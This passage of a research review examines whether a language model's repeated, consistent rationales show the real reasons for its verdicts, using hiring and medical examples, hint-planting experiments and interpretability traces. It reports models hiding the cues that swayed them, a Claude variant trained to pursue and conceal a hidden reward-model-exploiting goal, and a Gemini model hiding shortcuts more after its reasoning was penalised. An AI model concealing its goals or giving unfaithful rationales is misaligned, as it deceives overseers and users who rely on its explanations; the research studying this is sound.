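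It is less clear which unexpected questions work best. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* predicted that inconsistencies about peripheral details would give liars away more than inconsistencies about central ones, but found that they did not.

These results come mostly from volunteers and staged events, and they concern people who are trying to deceive. A language model can give an unfaithful rationale without trying to deceive anyone. The testimony research therefore can't predict how often models repeat themselves. It does refute the general claim that invented accounts vary more than true ones.

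### When agreement predicts a correct answer

Consistency is better evidence of accuracy than of honesty. In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, Gilbert and Fisher had people recall an event twice. Details that people gave both times were 95% accurate, while the few on which they contradicted themselves were 49% accurate. Omitting or adding a detail was a much weaker sign of error, since 93% of omitted details and 87% of added ones were accurate.

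Developers use self-consistency decoding, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, to get better answers from language models. The model generates several chains of thought for the same question, and the software returns the most common final answer. Suppose a model answers correctly in 40% of runs and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears in 10% of runs, so the correct one will usually win the vote. If the model instead makes the same error whenever it is wrong, that wrong answer appears in 60% of runs and usually wins.

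Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much voting among repeated answers helps. Eight model configurations each answered 1,171 problems eight times. On a set of 500 math problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors in single answers. On the other four sets, it removed 16% for models that reason at length before answering and 9% for models that don't.

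Agreement between runs also helps show which answers to trust. Becker and Soatto tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with questions on subjects including common sense, medicine, law and physics. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Counting how many of five runs agreed scored 0.79 for GPT-3.5 and 0.80 for GPT-4.

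The paper's own method, which weights explanations by how well they follow from the question, reached 0.80 and 0.86. This is a clear improvement for GPT-4 and a slight one for GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, the method did a little worse than existing ones on two sets of short questions.

Agreement across a model's answers is limited evidence that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives, with the same meaning though not always the same wording, in all of 15 random samples and in its single most likely response. According to Althoubi, a standard detector that looks for variation in meaning scored 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing.

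When a model reasons before answering, its errors are more likely to repeat. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 model, each with reasoning switched on and off, on five sets of problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model, on hard science questions with four options, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of voting.

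A vote can also be unanimous for reasons unrelated to the question. Althoubi cites Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the options' positions in the list. Althoubi cautions that students submitted the runs separately, with no record of the exact model versions.

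Consistency across cases has a similar problem. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. This link held between models but not within a single model, so it can help a hospital choose a model but can't help a doctor judge one answer.

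### Why a correct answer is different from a faithful rationale

Agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness because many questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Different lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to differ from one another, unless the model is prone to a particular one. This argument doesn't apply to rationales, because the application and the word "reject" may be enough for the model to produce the same reason each time, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

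Becker and Soatto found that the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to an explanation was a poor guide even to whether the answer it supported was correct. They had the model write explanations for correct and incorrect answers, and the probabilities of the two groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Repeated sampling favors probable explanations, so a frequent explanation may well support a wrong answer. Their own method doesn't test faithfulness, because a reason can follow from the question without having influenced the answer.

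The studies of agreement also use questions with known answers. Hiring decisions rarely have a known answer, so the recruiter can't assume that a verdict is more likely to be right because the model repeats it.

Even when the correct answer is known, it doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful. Suppose a model outputs "diagnosis A" in ten runs, cites the patient's fever each time, and a laboratory test confirms the diagnosis. The test doesn't show whether the model relied on the fever or on the patient's age. Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers can even come with less faithful rationales than wrong ones.

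## How a model comes to repeat a reason it did not use

When a model explains its verdict afterwards, it produces the explanation in a second computation that starts from the verdict. This alone can make the same reason appear in every run, even if that reason played no part in the verdict.

### The verdict and the rationale as two computations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the two computations as functions. X is the input, Y the verdict and Z the rationale:

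Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

The U terms stand for everything else that shapes the output, such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness of sampling. For the screening model, f turns the application into "reject", and g turns the application plus the word "reject" into "limited leadership experience".

The second function receives the verdict but no information about how the first function reached it. In effect, it produces a justification for the verdict, but the recruiter wanted to know the cause. The two are the same if the leadership record caused the rejection, but not if the employment gap did.

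Chen and colleagues relied on this when they had models justify answers the models had not chosen. The recruiter could do the same by replacing "reject" with "advance" in the text and asking for the reason. The model would probably cite the candidate's nine years in logistics.

The functions simplify how a language model works, because the same network performs both steps. While it generates the rationale, it can draw on internal states that it computed while processing the application, though it does not have to. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they write that models have no access to the process behind their outputs.

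An experiment by Cheah and colleagues shows that a model can have such information without disclosing it. They inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the options are "to be helpful" and "to take credit". If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer from the first to the second, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

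Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to answer yes or no when asked whether inserted words had changed their own decision. The correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the models explained their decisions, they still had trouble mentioning the insertions they had correctly identified as influential. The training may have taught them only which kinds of words tend to change answers, not how to recognize what influenced their own decisions. Testing this would require comparing the models with outside observers. Either way, the models' rationales left out information they could give when asked directly.

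### Why the second computation keeps giving the same answer

Models learn from text in which people give a few standard reasons for each kind of decision. People explain job rejections by too little experience or a missing qualification, diagnoses by textbook symptoms, and refusals by rules and policies. They rarely explain a rejection by the candidate's name, even when the name made the difference, because a recruiter influenced by a name would seldom notice it or write it down.

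The conventional reasons are therefore the most probable continuations after "reject", and the application determines which of them fits best. A candidate with one year of leadership gets "limited leadership experience", and a candidate without a degree gets "no relevant degree". These rationales are more convincing than those of the program with one fixed sentence because they vary sensibly between candidates. People may explain themselves in a similar way, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

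Suppose that the candidate's name affects the screening model's verdict. The recruiter makes two copies of the application, identical except that one carries the name Yusuf Demir and the other Thomas Clark, and runs the model 100 times on each. The model rejects Demir with probability 0.9 and Clark with probability 0.2. Whenever it has generated "reject", it cites leadership with probability 0.92 and lack of budget responsibility with probability 0.08, whatever the name. The recruiter can expect roughly these results:

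| Name on the application | Rejections | Rationales citing leadership | Rationales citing budget responsibility | Rationales citing the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf Demir | 90 | 83 | 7 | 0 |
| Thomas Clark | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Changing the name removes 70 rejections in 100 runs, but the mix of reasons for rejection stays the same. In the notation above, the name affects Z only through Y. For a given verdict, the rationales have the same distribution under either name, so nobody could detect the name's influence by reading them. Running the model another thousand times on Demir's application would only give a more precise estimate of the 92%.

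Even if the leadership record also contributed to the rejections, the rationale omits the factor that explains why one copy did so much worse than the other.

The model also has to explain the 80 runs in which it advances Clark. The application states that the candidate led a team of four, so the model can cite "proven leadership experience." It then cites the same line of the résumé against Demir and in favor of Clark, and each rationale fits its verdict. The recruiter would discover this only by comparing the two copies, which is a check of consistency across cases.

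This account also explains when invented reasons will vary. If leadership is the candidate's one visible weakness, ten runs will tend to cite it. If the application has five equally visible weaknesses, the rationales will spread across them. The candidate's name could have decided the verdict in both cases. The stability of a post-hoc rationale may therefore reflect how clearly the application points to one conventional reason, and that clarity can be unrelated to the actual reason for the verdict.

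### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In the hiring example, we know the actual reason only because we stipulated it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare part of a real model's computation with its explanation. They searched the internal activity of the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for features, patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features influence others as the model produces an output.

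The researchers can test such a trace by changing an intermediate step. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then outputs "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento" instead.

For the sum 36 + 59, the trace showed two routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. The routes then combine. If the first puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, for example, only 95 is possible. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

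The researchers traced the computation that produced "95" but not the one that produced the description, so their explanation for the mismatch is a conjecture. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance and develops its own methods. This fits the account of conventional reasons, since schoolbooks explain addition by carrying and hardly any text describes the method the model uses.

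The trace of the sum is also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artifacts. The researchers found good evidence for the parallel routes, but they can't rule out that something like carrying also happens in a part of the computation they didn't see. The model's explanation is also partly right, because the model does work out the last digit separately.

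An observer without access to the model's internal states would be unlikely to notice the mismatch. The schoolbook method and the parallel routes give the same sums, so anyone who believed the explanation would predict all the model's correct answers. The explanation is therefore faithful in the predictive sense, and only the trace shows that it misdescribes the process. The influence of a name is easier to detect, because the recruiter can change the name and compare the number of rejections.

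### Training that rewards the text

Developers train models further by rewarding outputs that human or model raters prefer. A rater who reads "limited leadership experience" as the reason for a rejection can judge whether it is clear and sensible. But the rater can't see what caused the rejection, so a convincing rationale earns the same reward whether or not it is faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues link the plausibility of self-explanations to this optimization for coherent and helpful text. They add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes users more likely to accept explanations that match what they already believe. Some of the research they review found that a model's explanation often persuaded people even when the model's prediction was wrong.

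Such training can also make an invented reason more stable. In the earlier example with temperature 1, the model cited leadership in 55% of runs. If raters like that reason best and training raises its score from 2.0 to 4.0, the model will cite it in 90% of runs, and the chance that ten runs in a row will cite it rises from 0.2% to about one in three. The employment gap still causes the rejection. A recruiter who compared the two versions would find the new one far more consistent and might trust it more.

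Training a model on rationales can also change its verdicts, because the same network generates both. But rewarding approved text does not require the rationale to reflect what caused the verdict.

In an experiment Anthropic described in 2025, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score outputs during training. They also penalized the variant during training for mentioning those biases. When asked directly, the model was reluctant to reveal its goal, but the researchers found features inside it that represented the biases and contributed to its behavior. The penalty had changed what the model wrote about its goal but had not removed the goal. Because the researchers deliberately built such a model, the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

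It has also happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to a Google model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage from Google's safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the training, while in a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions, although it comes from one small training run.

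Training can improve faithfulness if the reward depends on the verdict as well as the text. Cheah and colleagues rewarded their models when an explanation mentioned an inserted phrase if, and only if, the phrase had changed the answer. To compute this reward, they had to run the model with and without the phrase, which raters who only read explanations don't do. The correlation between influence and mention across a set of questions rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set kept out of training.

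The gains carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Some of the researchers' insertions were random words, and others were phrases that suggest a user's opinion. Llama transferred a little of what it had learned from random words to opinions, but not the other way round, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A company that trained its screening model to disclose one kind of influence therefore couldn't assume that the model would also disclose the effect of a name.

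### When the reasoning comes before the verdict

A chain of thought seems to undermine the account of two computations, because it reverses their order:

Z = g(X, U_Z)

Y = f(X, Z, U_Y)

The reasoning text Z now helps produce the verdict. But X still appears in the second function, so the application can also influence the verdict without passing through the written reasoning.

How much of a model's reasoning passes through the text depends on whether the model needs the text. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes Google DeepMind research as showing that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model can't complete the task without it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) gives the clearest cases, systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps, for example by passing them to a separate program that computes the answer.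 If the screening model only writes "years of leadership: 1" and ordinary code rejects everyone with fewer than three, the written number determines the verdict, and the candidate's name can matter only by changing that number.

Most hiring prompts are not like this, because a model can output "reject" without any written reasoning.

Wang argues that researchers should by default assume that a model reasons in its internal states and that the written text is a partial report. In some of the studies that Wang reviews, researchers could predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct before it finished writing its reasoning, and could stop it early with little or no loss of performance. In another study, replacing the written reasoning with meaningless filler text preserved much of its benefit on some tasks, so the extra steps of computation must have produced part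 of that benefit regardless of the words.

In this position paper, Wang concedes that many experiments change the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at once, which makes it hard to tell which mattered. Wang also limits the conclusion to ordinary settings and accepts that the written text can be central when a task requires explicit steps.

Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same model. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. The researchers also gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, and suggested a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and wrote down a cosine of 0.8 before giving its answer.

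Between these extremes, a model may use some of the concepts behind its reasoning without writing them down. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions directly and again after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an internal state into features, to find the features active at the answer in both conditions. They then deleted these shared features while each model answered directly and measured how far the probability of its answer fell.

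Deleting the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while deleting the same number of other active features had almost no effect. So the chain of thought involved concepts that the direct answer depended on. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the deletion's effect. When the overlap was above the median, deletion had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a case study, Wang and colleagues also found that the written reasoning did not always include concepts that helped cause the answer.

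The experiments included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the chain of thought, so the results don't cover cases where the reasoning changed the answer. The models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters.

Newer models may do more of their computation outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A reader can learn less from a model's chain of thought as more of the computation happens this way.

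A chain of thought can determine the verdict and still leave out what drove it. Cheah and colleagues distinguish whether a verdict depends on a rationale from whether the rationale discloses what drove the verdict. Suppose the name influences which sentences the screening model writes. Under "Demir" its reasoning focuses on the single year of leadership, and under "Clark" it focuses on the nine years in logistics. Swapping the two texts would change the verdicts, so the verdicts do depend on the reasoning. The single year of leadership did help to produce Demir's rejection, and it may appear in all ten runs. But the model wrote about it because of the name, which never appears in the reasoning.

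## Experiments that compare the stated reason with the operative one

Researchers compare a model's stated reason with the operative one by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, they read the rationale to see whether it mentions what they changed. These experiments show that models often leave out a factor that changed their verdicts. Few of the experiments show whether a model leaves it out every time it answers the same question.

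### Hints planted in exam questions

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) established the design for these experiments. The researchers added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers, and the models justified those answers in their chains of thought without mentioning the cues. The models also gave stereotyped answers to questions about people and explained them on other grounds.

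Those models predate the ones trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of the newer kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

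Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Models switched in 10,276 cases with written hints, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning in all of them. As a second measure, Young used keyword rules and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

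| What the hint suggested | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword rules and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question marks this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
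| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases, and the other method in 82.6%. The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword rules accept any text with a phrase such as "professor believes", while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor, promises to work the problem out independently, and then argues its way to the professor's answer would pass the keyword rules but might fail Claude's test.

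Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Young reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported, but Young's hints were more explicit. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable. As classified by Claude Sonnet 4, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged hints in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's size did little to predict its rate.

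The hint about an earlier conversation is relevant to a recruiter who asks the same question again. If the recruiter asks in the same conversation, the model's earlier verdict is part of the text it continues from and can become an operative reason for the next one. In Young's experiment, a claim about an earlier answer swayed the models in only about 11% of attempts, but when it did, they seldom acknowledged it in their reasoning. Starting a separate run each time avoids this problem.

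Users may also see less than researchers do. Young searched for hint-related words in the models' reasoning and in the final answers users would read. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The keyword search is crude, but the gap is so large that someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers could rerun the model many times without learning about the hint.

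### Race and gender in simulated hiring

Exam hints are artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the one with Demir and Clark. They gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

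Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the differences in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, the rates differed by up to 12%, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

The researchers searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had flipped the decision.

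Some of those 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, because a model's output can change between runs. But random flips should go both ways, so chance alone would not explain why this model's interview rate was 10% to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to consider race and gender also gave them a reason not to write about either. The experiment shows that a model given this instruction can still make a biased decision and write a neutral rationale, but not what the models would have written without it.

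Karvonen and Marks had a second way to check that race and gender were operative. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the directions in the open models' internal states that distinguished the groups. They then shifted each résumé's internal states to the midpoint between the groups. This brought the gap below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, even when the résumé had no name and only a college affiliation hinted at race. They ran this check on the open models but searched for mentions in the commercial ones, so no single model has both kinds of evidence.

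Asking for a rationale also changed the decisions. With the same company details, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The gap returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. A company that audits its model with rationales but deploys it without them could therefore miss the gap.

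Another hiring experiment measured what affects a model's scores in much more detail. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, generated 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of values for attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and first name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs three times. Because the attributes vary independently, the average difference in score between two values of an attribute is the causal effect of changing it.

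The largest penalties went to freelancers with too little experience or no record on the platform. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, though the weight of other attributes differed between groups. The scores were very consistent, with only 2.48% of the pairs getting different scores in the three runs, and never by more than one point out of ten. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation of each score. Hoffmann and colleagues analyzed the scores, and a natural next step would be to check whether the explanations cite the attributes with the largest weights.

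### Labels attached to equivalent texts

Language models also judge other models' writing, and an explanation of why one text is better can be as wrong as an explanation of a rejection. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing only the labels on the texts. In most of their experiments, the texts were two summaries of a document. One model had written both summaries, which said the same thing in different words. Five small open models chose the better summary, or declared a tie, and explained their choice. The summaries came without labels, with labels attributing them to a language model or an older program, with those labels swapped, or with a meaningless badge.

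The clearest result came from the condition without labels. Under the ordinary prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie between two equivalent summaries. They picked a winner and wrote a few sentences about its merits. When a different prompt required them to quote evidence on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before scoring, and add none later, the same judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases. Most of the earlier preferences, and the reasons given for them, therefore depended on the prompt.

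The results with labels are less clear. Tapwal and colleagues took the verdicts that changed when labels appeared and calculated the share that moved in the direction the label favored. Under the ordinary prompt, this share was 1.00 with the original labels and close to 0 with the swapped ones. The share doesn't measure how many verdicts changed, so it would be 1.00 even if only one verdict in a hundred did. A judge that simply preferred one label should also have followed it after the swap, which would have kept the share high.

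They also report that the explanations changed a great deal when the labels changed and the verdict did not, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical explanations) to 1. These figures are probably not on the stated scale. Their formula for distance is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, and two short texts about the same pair of summaries would hardly ever be that dissimilar. In another experiment in the same paper, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the ordinary prompt gave distances of 0.14 to 0.18, which are much more believable.

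When the models judged with swapped labels and then saw the correct ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% under the prompt that fixed the evidence first. This suggests that the first verdicts had little basis, despite their confident explanations. The researchers used temperature 0 throughout, without repeated runs or confidence intervals, and all five judges are small models that newer ones have long surpassed.

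### Cues for models that resist hints

A hidden-cue test can measure whether a model discloses a cue only if the model follows it. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less than the company's earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made its tests less informative. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though far less often when a hint points to a wrong answer. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, found something similar for demographic cues. They built sets of altered texts on disease detection, résumé screening and workplace violence and tested five models on them. The commercial models were markedly less sensitive to demographic details, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained the sensitivity away.

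The test becomes noisier when a hint changes fewer answers. If a hint moves 2% of 500 answers to the hinted option, there are ten cases to examine. But if the model would also switch to that option in 1% of repeated attempts without the hint, about five of those ten switches have nothing to do with the hint. In those five cases, a rationale that omits the hint is accurate.

A model that resists hints may still give unfaithful rationales. Models may most readily disclose the hints that point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may also ignore a planted answer but respond to a detail that wouldn't normally count as a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a moral dilemma in which swapping the pedestrians' genders exposed a misleading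 explanation, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation.

One solution is to use cues that a helpful model might reasonably follow. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. This information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives documents that software fetches for it.

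Among answers that matched the user's views, the reasoning of all 15 models contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer more often when the information came in the user's message than when the same words came from a tool. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain summaries also led to more disclosure than raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 0.07.

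The same effect could arise in hiring. A recruiter who types "we prefer people without career gaps" into the prompt may see the model cite that preference in its reasoning. If the software instead retrieves the recruiter's old emails, the model may pick up the same preference from them without mentioning it.

A weakness of the experiment is that the answers matched the cue only 43% to 58% of the time. Each question had two sides and the cue favored each in turn, so a model that ignored the cue when choosing a side would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without a cue, which suggests that the cue prompted it to take a side but doesn't show that the cue determined which one. Some of the reasoning that didn't mention the user's views may therefore have been accurate.

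Another method changes the reasoning itself instead of adding cues. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model's reasoning, explanation and answer had to support the same conclusion, unless the text openly identified a reason for the change, and the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer. Twelve open reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases across 7,186 problems, mostly because their reasoning and answers supported different conclusions.

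That failure is a lack of rationale-verdict consistency, which a reader can easily spot, unlike the problem with the neutral justifications in the hiring experiment. The second requirement is questionable. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model fails if it notices the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, because its conclusion did not change. This may partly explain why failures were concentrated in mathematics and code, where a competent model can often find the error.

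### Which experiments repeated their runs

Most of these experiments were not designed to measure whether the same input produces the same reasons each time.

| Experiment | How it tested the operative reason | What it shows about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Added hints to questions | Nothing across runs, because each version ran once |
| Karvonen and Marks | Changed names and colleges | The same silence across many résumés, not across repeated runs |
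| Hoffmann and colleagues | Varied every attribute independently | Three runs, compared by score |
| Tapwal and colleagues | Changed labels on fixed texts | Changes in explanations between labels, not between runs |
| Gema and colleagues | Added information about the user | Three runs, pooled into one rate |
| Han and colleagues | Inserted flawed reasoning | Agreement between reasoning and answer within one output |
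| Bolla and colleagues | Deleted the cited concepts | Ten runs, compared by text, cited concepts and answer |

Claude Sonnet 4 found that the rationales acknowledged the hint in about 70% of Young's cases. The models might acknowledge it in about 70% of runs on every question, in which case a user who asked ten times would almost certainly find out about it. Or they might always acknowledge it on 70% of questions and never on the rest, where their rationales would be consistent about the hint but always unfaithful. Both patterns produce the same average, so running each question once can't distinguish them.

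Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally that faithfulness tests overlook this randomness. Many of the tests assume that a model given the same input produces the same output for the same reasons, but both its answers and its explanations can vary. If they do, a researcher who compares one run before a change with one run after it can't tell the effect of the change from random variation.

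The hiring experiment still gives some indication of what repeated runs would show. If Claude 4 Sonnet had mentioned race or gender in 5% of its reasoning texts, there would have been about a 4% chance of finding no mention in 63 texts, so the true rate was probably lower. Even at 5%, a recruiter who ran the same application ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mention of race or gender in any of the ten rationales.

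Matton and colleagues come closest to directly showing a stable omission. In their nurse example, GPT-3.5's explanations left out gender across repeated runs. But their measure doesn't assess how similar the explanations are to one another.

### Ten runs and a removal test on the same questions

Bolla and colleagues measured both consistency across runs and the effect of the cited reasons. They tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and compared all 45 pairs of runs.

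The causal score in the table is the share of cited concepts that changed the answer when the researchers deleted them.

| Model | Similarity of reasoning texts | Overlap of cited concepts | Runs that gave the same answer | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
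| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The texts of these rationales resemble each other closely, but two runs seldom cite the same concepts. The overlap is the number of concepts that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists. Two lists of four concepts with one in common have an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14, which is about the highest average that any model reached.

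The choice of consistency measure also affects whether more consistent models appear less faithful. Across the six models, the rank correlation between consistency and causal score was about −0.8 when consistency was measured by text similarity, but only about −0.1 when it was measured by the overlap of cited concepts. Both figures are rough, but anyone who reports that consistent models are less faithful needs to say how they measured consistency.

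The study reports a correlation of −0.466 between the causal score and the consistency of the answers across all 900 combinations of model and question. The correlation was also negative within each model, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. When MiniMax gave the same answer in nearly every run, only about 4% of the concepts it cited changed the answer when deleted. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that keeps giving one answer may be relying on a stable shortcut instead of stable reasoning.

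They draw a similar conclusion from agreement between models. Two different models gave the same answer to about 81% of questions but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Two runs of a single model shared even fewer, about 7% on average going by the table, so the low overlap between models probably reflects how loosely models choose which concepts to list, rather than different ways of reaching the same answer.

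### What the removal score counts

A less interesting explanation for the negative correlation is that a confident answer is harder to change. Suppose a model chooses between diagnoses A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.60 on another. On both questions, deleting the fever lowers A's logit by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. With softmax at temperature 1, A's probability falls to 0.97 on the first question and 0.36 on the second. The fever had the same influence on the logit both times, but only the second deletion is likely to change the answer, so the removal test will usually count the fever as unused on the first question.

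MiniMax's causal score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on shortcuts when questions are easy. However, a model that is sure of an easy answer for good reasons would also score low on easy questions. Comparing answer probabilities before and after each deletion, as Matton and colleagues do, would detect influence too small to change the answer.

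Random changes, by contrast, raise the score. OpenBioLLM gives its usual answer in 73% of runs, so two runs on an unchanged question will disagree at least 27% of the time. Its causal score is 28%, and nearly all of that could be noise if the removal test used the same temperature as the repeated runs. Under the same assumption, at least 9% of MiniMax's answers would change with nothing deleted, compared with its score of 13%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 8% and 33%. After subtracting these random changes, DeepSeek-R1 still scores higher than MiniMax, but OpenBioLLM does not.

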